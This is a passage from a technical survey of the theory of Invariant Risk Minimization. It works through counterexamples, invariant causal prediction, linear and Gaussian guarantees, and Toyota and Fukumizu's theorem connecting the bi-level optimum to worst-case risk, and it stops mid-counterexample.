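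Koyama and Yamaguchi have a second theorem whose assumptions exclude this situation. They propose choosing the invariant feature with the highest mutual information with $Y$, a measure of how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the target. They prove that this gives the lowest worst-case risk if some invariant feature satisfies the controllability condition and all invariant features are functions of a single one. The second assumption fails in the example, because a feature from which one could compute both $X_1$ and $X_2$ would reveal the entire input, which is not invariant. Selecting by mutual information in environments with negative $\theta$ would then also pick $X_2$.

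### The equivalence claimed in 2019

The example does not refute the claim as Arjovsky and colleagues state it, because their set of environments is much larger than the family indexed by $\theta$. Their set contains all valid interventions, including those that fix every input at a chosen value. For the squared loss, this allows a short proof of the claim, which they left unproved.

Let $m(x)$ be the mean of $Y$ given the values that its direct causes have in the input $x$. Consider the environment in which an intervention holds all inputs at $x$. The representation then has only the value $\Phi(x)$, and the best prediction is $m(x)$. If one map $w$ is optimal in all environments, it must satisfy $w(\Phi(x)) = m(x)$, and this holds for every $x$. An invariant predictor is therefore the causal mean. Next, raise the noise variance of $Y$ in the same environment to its upper limit $\sigma^2_{\max}$.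 Any predictor $f$ has the error

$$\sigma^2_{\max} + (f(x) - m(x))^2$$

there, while the error of $m$ never exceeds $\sigma^2_{\max}$ in any environment. So $m$ has the lowest worst-case risk, and it is the only predictor that does.

The first half of this argument also works in Toyota and Fukumizu's version of the fixed-conditional domain set, because it too contains environments with constant inputs. A predictor that is invariant across that whole set must equal the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$, and by the earlier proof its worst-case risk is the lowest possible. Invariance across all environments guarantees the lowest worst-case risk in both sets because both include extreme environments. The two-bit family and the family of Kamath and colleagues have no environments with constant inputs, which is why a constant prediction of 0 can count as invariant in both.

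### Several predictors can share the lowest worst-case risk

The second half of the argument does not hold for the fixed-conditional domain set. The conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ is fixed there, and its variance may be larger for some values of $X_1$ than for others, so we cannot raise the noise of $Y$ to a common maximum. A predictor can then make avoidable errors where the variance is low without raising its worst-case risk.

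For a concrete case, suppose that

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_1 = x_1) = 1 + \frac{x_1^2}{1 + x_1^2}.$$

This is 1 at $x_1 = 0$ and approaches 2 as $x_1$ moves away from zero in either direction. The risk of the conditional mean $m$ is the average of this variance over the distribution of $X_1$. It is below 2 in every environment, but some environments bring it as close to 2 as one likes, so the worst-case risk, read as a supremum, is 2. Now take the predictor

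$$f(x_1) = m(x_1) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + x_1^2}}.$$

Its squared deviation from $m$ is $1/(1+x_1^2)$, and its mean squared error at $x_1$ is

$$1 + \frac{x_1^2}{1 + x_1^2} + \frac{1}{1 + x_1^2} = 2.$$

The risk of $f$ is 2 in every environment, so its worst-case risk is also 2. Both $f$ and $m$ minimise the worst-case risk, although $f$ has a higher risk than $m$ in every environment. At $x_1 = 0$, the error of $f$ is twice that of $m$. Nor is $f$ invariant in the sense of IRM, because $m$ improves on it using the same feature. In this set, then, the invariant predictor $m$ is optimal, but so is $f$, which is not invariant. IRM would not return $f$, since $m$ has a lower risk in any training environment. Christiansen and colleagues note more generally that a minimiser of the worst-case risk may not be unique or even exist, so they define successful generalisation by how close a predictor comes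 to the lowest achievable worst-case risk.

The invariant predictor can share the lowest worst-case risk with a predictor that does better in every environment. In the family with the parameter $\theta$, consider the predictor $0.3\,(x_1 + x_2)$, which uses both inputs and is not invariant, so the constraint of IRM rules it out. The same calculation as before gives it a loss of $0.44 + 0.09\,\theta$. Since $\theta$ is less than $1/3$ in every environment of the family, this loss is always below the 0.47 of $f_1$, the best invariant predictor. As $\theta$ approaches $1/3$ the loss rises towards 0.47, so the two predictors have the same worst-case risk. That value is the lowest possible, because in the limit $X_2$ is always 0 and no predictor can do better than $f_1$. In the fixed-conditional domain set, no predictor could beat the conditional mean in every environment, because the set contains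 environments in which $X_2$ is independent of everything else. The family of Kamath and colleagues only approaches such an environment.

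## What had been proved by 2022, and what had not?

A guarantee for IRM requires proof that predictors that are invariant across the training environments are also invariant across the others, and that the predictor selected by the bi-level problem has the lowest worst-case risk. By 2022, there were theorems about the first condition for linear models, but very little had been proved about the second.

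### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of using several environments to find stable relations is older than IRM. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, whose journal version appeared in 2016, wanted to find the causes of a target, not to predict it well. They assume a linear relation

$$Y^e = \gamma^* \cdot X^e + \varepsilon^e,$$

in which the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the inputs with non-zero coefficients. Call the set of these inputs $S^*$. The inputs may otherwise have any distribution. In a linear structural equation model the direct causes of $Y$ form such a set, as long as the interventions act on the inputs and not on $Y$. Nobody needs to know which inputs an intervention has changed.

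The method tests, for every subset of the inputs, whether the regression of $Y$ on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment. It reports only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. $S^*$ should pass, and when it does, all the reported inputs belong to $S^*$. With finite data, a test at level $\alpha$ wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so the reported inputs include no false cause with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

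Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data on gene knockouts. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the experiments with interventions than in those without, so the empty subset fails. Once they condition on the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the two sets of experiments no longer differ significantly, so the subset containing only that gene passes.

However, the method may miss some causes or report none. With a single environment it should always report none, because there is no second environment that could rule out the empty subset. A second theorem gives conditions under which the method finds all the direct causes. Arjovsky and colleagues summarise it as requiring Gaussian data, a linear structural equation model and certain types of intervention.

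A simplified version of the three-variable example shows why the type of intervention matters. Let $X_1$ have variance 1, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. A second environment differs only in that either the variance of $X_1$ or the variance of the noise in $X_2$ rises to 4. The results below follow from the regression formulas.

| Inputs in the regression | Error in the first environment | Passes if only $X_1$ changes | Passes if only the noise in $X_2$ changes |
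|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | no | yes |
| $X_1$ | 1 | yes | yes |
| $X_2$ | 0.667 | no | no |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.5 | yes | no |

If only $X_1$ changes, the subsets that pass have $X_1$ in common, so the method correctly returns it as the cause. If only the noise in $X_2$ changes, the empty subset passes, so the method returns no causes.

IRM's bi-level problem behaves in the opposite way on the same data. In the first case, it keeps both inputs and predicts $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, which is the best predictor in both environments. It uses $X_2$ because the relation between $Y$ and $X_2$ is the same in both training environments. In the second case, if the representation is linear, it returns $X_1$, the cause. Invariant causal prediction returns an input only if every acceptable explanation includes it, whereas IRM chooses the acceptable explanation with the lowest training error. Theorems about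 invariant causal prediction therefore don't automatically apply to IRM.

The older method is also limited in practice, because it searches over subsets of the inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets. It assumes that the causes of $Y$ are among the inputs themselves, which is implausible for pixels, and that the noise in $Y$ does not change between environments. Its guarantees cover which inputs are causes, but not the risk of a predictor.

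### The linear theorem of 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues set out to remove several of these restrictions. In their Theorem 9, the relevant variables are hidden. There is a vector $Z_1$ of $c$ invariant features and a vector $Z_2$ of $q$ spurious ones, and

$$Y^e = \gamma \cdot Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S\,(Z_1^e, Z_2^e),$$

where $S$ is a fixed matrix that mixes the features into $d$ observed inputs. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$, while $Z_2^e$ may correlate with both in any way. The inputs are like microphones in a room, each of which picks up all the speakers at different volumes. No single microphone records only one speaker, but the right combination of microphones can isolate a voice. The theorem assumes that such a combination exists for the invariant features, i.e. that some matrix $\tilde S$ recovers $Z_1$ from $X$. The ideal predictor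 is then $v^* \cdot X$ with $v^* = \tilde S^\top \gamma$, since this equals $\gamma \cdot Z_1$. The data need not be Gaussian, and there need not be a causal graph.

The representation is a $d \times d$ matrix $\Phi$ of rank $r$, and $w$ is linear too. Together they predict $v \cdot X$ with $v = \Phi^\top w$. For the squared loss, $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in environment $e$ exactly when it satisfies the normal equations of least squares:

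$$\Phi\, \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\, \Phi^\top w = \Phi\, \mathbb{E}[X^e Y^e].$$

Substituting $Y^e = v^* \cdot X^e + \varepsilon^e$ turns this into

$$\Phi\, q_e = 0, \qquad q_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,(v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e].$$

Each training environment thus produces a vector $q_e$ that $\Phi$ must map to zero. A matrix of rank $r$ maps only a subspace of dimension $d - r$ to zero. If the vectors $q_e$ span more than $d - r$ dimensions, no $\Phi$ of rank $r$ can map them all to zero.

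The authors' assumption is that this happens for every wrong predictor. They say that $n$ training environments lie in linear general position of degree $r$ if $n > d - r + d/r$ and

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\big\{\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,u - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]\big\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} > d - r \quad \text{for every } u \neq 0.$$

Setting $u = v - v^*$ rules out every $v$ except $v^*$. So if a representation of rank $r$ has one linear map $w$ that is optimal in all the training environments, the resulting predictor must be $\gamma \cdot Z_1$. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude from this that the predictor is invariant across all environments, including those without data.

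The number $d - r + d/r$ comes from counting conditions. The vector $u$ has $d$ free coordinates. The first $d - r$ of the vectors $q_e$ can fill a subspace of dimension $d - r$ without restricting $u$. Each further vector must lie in that subspace, which imposes $r$ conditions on $u$. The conditions outnumber the free coordinates when $r(n - d + r) > d$, which rearranges to $n > d - r + d/r$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that with this many environments, the sets of input covariances that violate general position have measure zero, so covariances drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it with probability one.

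### Why the rank cannot simply go up

For ten inputs, the theorem gives the following numbers. The inequality is strict, so the number of environments has to exceed the threshold.

| Rank $r$ | $d - r$ | $d/r$ | Threshold | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

Arjovsky and colleagues find it encouraging that a representation of higher rank needs fewer environments, because it also discards less information. But the data limit the rank. Even for the correct predictor $v^*$, $q_e$ is the nonzero vector $-\mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]$, which measures how the inputs correlate with the noise in $Y$. The representation $\Phi$ has to map this vector to zero too. If these vectors span $k$ dimensions across the training environments, the rank of $\Phi$ can be at most $d - k$.

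Suppose that the inputs are the unmixed features and that the correlations between the spurious features and the noise span all $q$ spurious dimensions. Then $\Phi$ must discard all $q$ spurious features, so its rank is at most $c$. At rank $c$ the threshold becomes $q + 1 + q/c$. With five invariant and five spurious features, rank 5 is possible and eight environments are enough. With one invariant and nine spurious features, only rank 1 is possible, which takes 20 environments. A full-rank representation would need only two environments, but it cannot discard any features because it maps only the zero vector to zero.

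The theorem gives a sufficient number of environments, which can be larger than necessary. In the three-variable example from the first section, $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so the threshold is 3 and the theorem requires four environments, but two were enough. The theorem requires more because its proof uses only the dimension of the subspace that $\Phi$ maps to zero. The proof does not use the orthogonality of $v$ to that subspace, which the earlier calculation relied on.

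### What the linear theorem leaves out

Worst-case risk does not appear in Theorem 9. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the theorem as the second of two steps from low training error to low error in all environments. The first step is the claim that low training error and invariance across all environments together lead to low error in all environments. They write that "one can show" this, and refer to standard error bounds. In a 2021 example by Kamath and colleagues, the bi-level problem selects the wrong one of two invariant predictors, which shows that the claim needs more assumptions.

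The theorem also does not establish that the solution of the bi-level problem has rank $r$. It assumes that someone has already found a representation of that rank. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) raises this serious objection. If $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in every training environment, then the representation that outputs only the final prediction $v \cdot X$ also satisfies the constraint, and its rank is 1. A search over all linear representations therefore always includes those of rank 1, however many invariant features there are.

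A small calculation shows that this can change the solution. Take three independent invariant features $A_1, A_2, A_3$ with $Y = A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. The spurious feature is $B = k\varepsilon$ plus independent noise of variance 1. There are three training environments, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 and 3. In environment $j$ the feature $A_j$ has variance 2 and the other two have variance 1. With $d = 4$ and $r = 3$ the threshold is 2.33, so three environments exceed it. Now consider the representation

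$$h = 1.050\,A_1 + 1.077\,A_2 + 0.927\,A_3 + 0.3\,B.$$

In all three environments, up to rounding, the best linear prediction from $h$ is $h$ itself, so the constraint holds. Its mean squared errors are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.12, whereas the invariant predictor $A_1 + A_2 + A_3$ has an error of 1 in each. The bi-level problem will therefore not select the invariant predictor. If $k$ is $-3$ in a new environment where the invariant features all have variance 1, the error of $h$ is about 3.7. (As described, the environments narrowly miss general position of degree 3, because $B$ is uncorrelated with the $A$s. Almost any slight change to the input covariances puts them in general position and barely alters these numbers.)

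The row for $r = 1$ is therefore the relevant one for the bi-level problem. With more than $2d - 1$ training environments in general position of degree 1, the only admissible linear predictors are $v^* \cdot X$ and the constant 0. The first has the lower training risk whenever the invariant features carry any information, so the solution is the invariant predictor. If the inputs are the variables of a linear structural equation model and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains all valid interventions, the argument in the previous section implies that this solution also has the lowest worst-case risk. Arjovsky and colleagues do not state this consequence. The result requires 20 environments for ten inputs and holds only for linear $\Phi$ and $w$.

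Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that they have no nonlinear version of their theorem. They had hoped that each environment would remove one degree of freedom from a nonlinear representation too, but were "unable to phrase such a 'nonlinear general position' assumption" and prove that it almost always holds. They left this to future work. They also call the linear theorem pessimistic, because the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the representation, while two or three were often enough in their experiments. One experiment had ten causes and ten effects of $Y$ as inputs and used three training environments, whereas the theorem requires more than 12 for a representation of rank 10. IRM still recovered the coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in every variant of the experiment. The theorem does not explain this result, but Arjovsky and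 colleagues suspect that in such problems only the invariant features can have the same relation to $Y$ in two different environments.

### A Gaussian model for classification

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed the solution of the bi-level problem directly, in a model of classification. The label $Y$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, the invariant and the spurious features are independent Gaussian vectors:

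$$Z_1 \sim N(Y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad Z_2 \sim N(Y\nu_e,\ \tau_e^2 I).$$

There are $c$ invariant and $q$ spurious features, as before. The parameters $\eta$, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the same in every environment, while the mean $\nu_e$ and the variance $\tau_e^2$ can change. The observed input is some injective function $f$ of all the features. The best classifier based on $Z_1$ alone computes the log-odds of the label as

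$$\frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2} \cdot Z_1 + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues call this the optimal invariant predictor. They prove two results for linear $f$, linear representations and $n$ training environments. If $n > q$, and the means and variances are not degenerate in a sense that they define, every admissible representation that yields a useful classifier does not use $Z_2$ at all, so the solution is the optimal invariant predictor. If $n \le q$ and the means $\nu_e$ are linearly independent, there is an admissible representation that uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment. This holds for both the logistic loss and the error rate.

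The proof of the second result constructs the spurious solution. It looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 and a number $a$ such that

$$p \cdot \nu_e = a\,\tau_e^2 \quad \text{in every training environment.}$$

This gives one equation per environment in the $q$ coordinates of $p$, so a solution exists when there are at most $q$ independent means. Given the label, the single feature $p \cdot Z_2$ has mean $aY\tau_e^2$ and variance $\tau_e^2$. Both change between environments, but their ratio does not. Because the log-odds depend only on this ratio, the feature adds $2a\,(p \cdot Z_2)$ to them in every training environment. The representation $(Z_1, p \cdot Z_2)$ therefore satisfies the constraint, and it contains more information about the label than $Z_1$ alone.

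The following example has one invariant feature with $\mu = \sigma = 1$, two spurious features and equally frequent labels. The first training environment has $\nu = (2, 0)$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, and the second has $\nu = (0, 2)$ and $\tau^2 = 2$. The equations give $p \approx (0.447, 0.894)$ and $a \approx 0.894$. The table shows the resulting error rates in the training environments and in two unseen environments where the spurious means have the opposite sign.

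| Features used | First environment | Second environment | First, reversed | Second, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$ | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| $Z_1$ and $p \cdot Z_2$ | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.441 | 0.645 |
| $p \cdot Z_2$ | 0.186 | 0.103 | 0.814 | 0.897 |

The classifier in the second row satisfies the IRM constraint and beats the invariant predictor in training, but it is wrong more than half the time when the second environment is reversed. The third row illustrates another theorem in the paper, which shows that a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and still have a lower error rate than the invariant predictor. With equally frequent labels, its error rate is lower in every training environment where $a\tau_e$ exceeds $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma$. Here $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma$ is 1 and $a\tau_e$ is 0.89 in the first environment and 1.26 in the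 second, so the condition holds only in the second.

Rosenfeld and colleagues expect problems with complex inputs, such as images, to have far more spurious features than environments, so most applications would have too few environments to meet the threshold. They tested the threshold with three invariant and six spurious features. With up to six training environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and did badly when the spurious correlations were reversed. With more than six, it came close to the invariant predictor. They trained IRM using an approximation to the bi-level problem, which they had to tune carefully to keep it from collapsing to the ERM solution.

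### One more environment, and the worst-case risk

The threshold in the first result appears to be too low by one. One of the non-degeneracy conditions requires a certain ratio of means and variances to differ between at least two environments. With exactly $q + 1$ environments whose means span the spurious dimensions, the means satisfy only one linear relation, which makes the ratio the same in every environment. The condition then cannot hold, and the conclusion can fail. A counterexample has one invariant feature with $\mu = \sigma^2 = 1$, one spurious feature, equal label frequencies and two environments, with $(\nu, \tau^2)$ equal to $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$. The representation $t Z_1 + Z_2$ has the optimal coefficient $2(t+1)/(t^2+1)$ in the first environment and $2(t+2)/(t^2+4)$ in the second. These are equal when $t^2 = 3t + 2$, so for $t \approx 3.56$ the coefficient is $2/3$ in both.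 The error rates are 0.109 and 0.087, compared with 0.159 for the invariant predictor. The number of environments exceeds $q = 1$, but the optimum of the bi-level problem still uses the spurious feature. With at least $q + 2$ environments, the condition can hold and the proof works.

This correction makes little difference to the comparison with the linear theorem of 2019. With three invariant and six spurious features, that theorem requires ten environments for a representation of rank 3. The corrected threshold for the Gaussian model is eight, and it covers representations of every rank. However, the Gaussian model is more restrictive, because all spurious features must have the same variance within an environment and must be independent of each other and of the invariant features given the label.

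Rosenfeld and colleagues also claim that above the threshold the solution has the lowest worst-case risk, but Toyota and Fukumizu write that the paper does not connect the bi-level optimum to the out-of-distribution risk. The proof of the linear result shows only that the solution has the same risk in every environment. If the set of all environments includes one with $\nu = 0$, where the spurious features carry no information, the previous section's argument about confounding-removing interventions completes the proof. So the inclusion holds in this model for linear representations, given enough non-degenerate training environments. For nonlinear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove only a negative result, about nearly optimal solutions of the penalised problem.

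Two later algorithms, Iterative Feature Matching (Chen and colleagues) and Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery (Wang and colleagues), reduced the number of environments that linear models require. Both differ from IRM, so their guarantees do not apply to solutions of IRM's bi-level problem.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main theoretical results up to 2022. The last two columns show whether each result concerns the worst-case risk and whether it concerns the solution of the bi-level problem.

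| Result | Data model | Representations | Conclusion | Worst-case risk | Bi-level solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues, 2015 | Linear, same noise in $Y$ everywhere | Subsets of the inputs | Reported inputs are causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$ | no | no |
| Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2015 to 2018 | Fixed conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ | The given feature $X_1$ | Conditional mean given $X_1$ is optimal | yes | no |
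| Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019 | Linear, with mixed features | Matrices of rank $r$ | Invariance in training carries over to all environments | no | no |
| Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020 | Any that satisfies controllability | Any invariant feature that satisfies it | Conditional mean given the feature is optimal | yes | no |
| Christiansen and colleagues, 2020 | Hidden causes, interventions on inputs | None | Causal function is optimal | yes | no |
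| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020 | Gaussian features given the label | Linear | Solution is the invariant predictor only with enough environments | claimed without a full proof | yes |
| Kamath and colleagues, 2021 | A family of discrete distributions | All functions | Solution can fail to be optimal | yes | yes |

Only the last two rows concern the solution of the bi-level problem. One covers only linear representations in a Gaussian model, and the other is a counterexample. None of these results shows that a solution has the lowest worst-case risk when the representation is nonlinear, as in a neural network.

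Some later work credits the 2019 paper with more than it proved. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, May 2026) states a general proposition that, for data from a structural equation model with "sufficient environment diversity", any solution of the bi-level problem recovers a representation that is sufficient for the causal features. The proof is a single sentence that refers to Theorem 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues and to the link between invariance and causal mechanisms. In the 2019 paper, however, the item numbered 1 is the three-variable example. The closest result is the linear theorem, which requires a linear model and a stated number of environments, and applies to representations of a given rank, not to any solution. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that they could not prove the extension to nonlinear models.

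Fokoué describes the diversity condition as environments that "span the do-distribution", meaning the distributions that interventions produce, but does not say how many environments this takes or how they must differ. If the condition means that the training environments include every possible intervention, the argument for the full set of valid interventions does show that an invariant predictor is the causal mean, but then no environments are unseen.

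## Under which conditions does the bi-level optimum minimise the worst-case risk?

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem is the first to connect the solution of the bi-level problem to the worst-case risk for nonlinear representations. They posted it as a preprint in July 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in January 2024. The theorem has two versions, one for the squared loss and one for the cross-entropy loss.

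### The two theorems

The input consists of two real vectors, $X_1$ with $d_1$ coordinates and $X_2$ with $d_2$. The set of all environments is the fixed-conditional domain set, which contains every environment whose conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $P^I(Y \mid X_1)$. The representation $\Phi$ and the predictor $w$ applied to its output can each be any continuous function.

Toyota and Fukumizu use distribution invariance. Write $\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ for the continuous representations that have it across the training environments, and $\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{all}}$ for those that have it across the whole set. The bi-level problem is then

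$$\min_{\Phi \in \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{tr}},\ w}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi).$$

If $Y$ has the same conditional distribution given $\Phi(X)$ in every training environment, a $w$ that minimises the sum of the training risks also minimises each of them. The problem therefore no longer needs a separate requirement that $w$ be optimal in each environment.

For the squared loss, the theorem has four conditions:

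- (i) $\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{tr}} = \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{all}}$, so a continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- (ii) The supports of $X_1$ in the training environments together cover all of $\mathbb{R}^{d_1}$.
- (iii) $d_1 \le d_{\mathcal H}$, so the feature space has at least as many dimensions as $X_1$.
- (iv) $Y$ has a conditional density $p^I(y \mid x_1)$ that is continuous in $x_1$ and $y$ jointly.

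Under these conditions, every solution of the bi-level problem has the lowest worst-case risk of all measurable functions of $X_1$ and $X_2$, including discontinuous functions and functions that no invariant representation could produce.

In the classification version, $Y$ is one of finitely many labels and the predictor outputs a probability for each. The first three conditions stay the same. Condition (iv) disappears, and another takes its place:

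- (v) At every value $x_1$, at least two labels have positive probability.

Neither version assumes a structural equation model, linearity or Gaussian data. Toyota and Fukumizu consider continuous representations more realistic than the linear ones in earlier theorems, because large enough neural networks can approximate a wide range of functions.

Requiring a fixed conditional distribution excludes the three-variable example from the original IRM paper, because the noise in $Y$ varies between its environments. The two-bit model meets the requirement, because its digit predicts the label equally well in every environment.

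### Invariance everywhere leaves only the invariant features

The main new step is the lemma that any continuous representation invariant across the whole fixed-conditional domain set depends only on $X_1$, so $\Phi(x_1, x_2) = \Psi(x_1)$ for some continuous $\Psi$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that $\Phi$ does depend on $X_2$. Then there are a value $x_1^*$ and two values $x_2^*$ and $x_2^{**}$ with

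$$\Phi(x_1^*, x_2^*) \ne \Phi(x_1^*, x_2^{**}).$$

Let $N$ be a set of target values whose probability given $x_1^*$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be two environments in which $X_1$ always equals $x_1^*$ and $Y$ follows $P^I(Y \mid x_1^*)$. In $a$, $X_2$ equals $x_2^*$ when $Y$ falls in $N$ and $x_2^{**}$ otherwise. In $b$, these two values are swapped. Both environments belong to the set of environments because that set does not restrict how $X_2$ relates to $Y$.

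Consider the feature value $h = \Phi(x_1^*, x_2^*)$. In environment $a$ it occurs exactly when $Y$ is in $N$, and in environment $b$ exactly when $Y$ is not. Therefore

$$P_a(Y \in N \mid \Phi(X) = h) = 1, \qquad P_b(Y \in N \mid \Phi(X) = h) = 0,$$

and $\Phi$ is not invariant after all. The continuity of $\Psi$ is immediate, since one can hold $x_2$ at any fixed value and read $\Psi$ off from $\Phi$.

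As a numerical example, let $Y$ be standard normal when $X_1 = 0$, and take the representation $\Phi = X_1 + 0.1\,X_2$, which depends only slightly on $X_2$. Let $N$ be the positive numbers, and let $X_2$ be $1$ or $-1$.

| Environment | $X_2$ when $Y > 0$ | $X_2$ when $Y \le 0$ | Probability that $Y > 0$ given $\Phi = 0.1$ | Mean of $Y$ given $\Phi = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.798 |
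| $b$ | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.798 |

The small weight on $X_2$ makes no difference because $X_1$ is constant in these environments. Any variation in $\Phi$ therefore comes from $X_2$, which reveals the sign of $Y$.

The lemma does not depend on environments this extreme, which never occur in real data. $X_1$ can vary within a small ball around $x_1^*$, and $X_2$ can be drawn from a small ball around $x_2^*$ or $x_2^{**}$. If the balls are small enough, the continuity of $\Phi$ keeps the two groups of feature values apart, and the conditional probabilities are still 1 and 0. But the lemma does need environments in which $X_2$ predicts $Y$ in opposite directions.

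The choice of $N$ requires $Y$ to be uncertain given $x_1^*$. In regression, this holds because $Y$ has a conditional density, and in classification, condition (v) guarantees it. If only one label were possible at $x_1^*$, $X_2$ could add no information about $Y$ there, so an invariant representation could depend on $X_2$.

### Why the training optimum is the conditional mean

Let $m(x_1)$ be the mean of $Y$ given $X_1 = x_1$. The predictor $m$ has the lowest worst-case risk over the fixed-conditional domain set, by the comparison with an environment where $X_2$ is independent of everything else. The remaining step is to show that the bi-level optimum is $m$.

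Take any solution $f$. Its representation is training-invariant, so by condition (i) it is invariant everywhere, and by the lemma it depends on $X_1$ alone. Hence $f(x_1, x_2) = w^*(x_1)$ for some continuous $w^*$. Toyota and Fukumizu suppose that $f$ does not have the lowest worst-case risk, and derive a contradiction in three steps.

1. **Some training environment exposes the difference.** If the worst-case risk of $w^*$ is higher than that of $m$, then $w^*$ has a higher risk than $m$ in some environment, possibly an unseen one. The two functions must therefore differ at some point. Both are continuous, so they differ throughout a small ball around that point. By condition (ii), some training environment gives this ball positive probability.

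2. **The difference raises the training risk.** For any function $w$ of $X_1$ and any environment $e$,
$$R^e(w) = R^e(m) + \mathbb{E}_e\big[\lVert w(X_1) - m(X_1)\rVert^2\big].$$
The last term is never negative, and for $w^*$ it is positive in the environment from the first step. The summed training risk of $w^*$ is therefore strictly higher than that of $m$.

3. **The conditional mean was available.** By condition (iii), a representation can copy $X_1$ into the first $d_1$ coordinates of the feature space and fill the rest with zeros. This representation is training-invariant because every environment has the same distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$. A continuous predictor on top of it can compute $m$. So the bi-level problem had a candidate with a lower training risk than its supposed solution.

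This argument proves more than the theorem states. If the training risks are finite and $w^*$ differs from $m$ at any point, the continuity of both functions and condition (ii) lead to the same contradiction. The solution is therefore unique as a function of the input and equals $m$ everywhere, although many pairs of $\Phi$ and $w$ produce it.

The inclusion can still be strict. The earlier example with a conditional variance between 1 and 2 satisfies condition (iv) if the noise is Gaussian, and in it both $m$ and a predictor that IRM would never return attain the lowest worst-case risk.

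The steps are the same for the cross-entropy loss, with the conditional distribution $p^I(\cdot \mid x_1)$ in place of the mean. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p^I$ to the predictor's output replaces the mean squared difference in the second step. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree.

### Condition (i) demands more than the proof needs

The proof relies on condition (i) only to conclude that every training-invariant representation depends on $X_1$ alone. One can therefore assume that conclusion directly:

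- (i′) Every continuous training-invariant representation depends on $X_1$ alone.

By the lemma, condition (i) implies (i′), but (i′) can hold without (i), even in ordinary cases. Suppose that label 1 has probability $1/(1 + e^{-x_1})$ and that the distribution of $X_1$ is symmetric around zero in every training environment. Both labels then have frequency 0.5 in each training environment, so a constant map is training-invariant. But in an environment where $X_1$ always equals 2, label 1 has frequency 0.88, so the constant map is not invariant there and condition (i) fails.

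This failure of condition (i) is harmless because a constant map ignores $X_2$ and is not the bi-level optimum, since its training risk is higher than that of a representation that keeps $X_1$. The same is true of the representation $|X_1|$. Both labels have probability 0.5 given $|X_1|$ in every training environment, but not in an environment where $X_1$ is always 2. More generally, condition (i) fails whenever all training environments have the same label frequencies and some unseen environment has different ones. Balanced data sets are common, so such failures may be too, but they do not imply that the guarantee is lost.

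The solution can be right even when (i′) fails. In the two-bit model, for example, sorting inputs by whether the digit and the colour agree gives a training-invariant representation that depends on the colour, but the bi-level problem still selects the digit. The same reasoning applies even though this model's inputs take finitely many values and do not cover a space of real vectors. The proof only requires that any training-invariant representation that depends on $X_2$ leads to a higher summed training risk than the conditional mean given $X_1$.

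One can also restrict $\Phi$ to a smaller class, such as linear maps or networks of a given size. This makes (i′) easier to satisfy, because it only has to hold within that class, but the third step then requires that the class can still express $m$. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' Gaussian model, for example, the solution among linear representations is the optimal invariant predictor once there are enough non-degenerate training environments. It therefore has the lowest worst-case risk over the full fixed-conditional domain set, which also contains non-Gaussian environments.

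### A harmless gap in the regression theorem

The first and third steps require $m$ to be continuous. Toyota and Fukumizu infer this from the continuity of the density in condition (iv), but a continuous density does not guarantee a continuous $m$. For a counterexample, let $X_1$ be a single number and let $\varepsilon = \min(|x_1|, 1)$. For $x_1 \neq 0$, let $Y$ come from $N(1/\varepsilon, 1)$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and from $N(0,1)$ otherwise. At $x_1 = 0$, let $Y$ always come from $N(0,1)$.

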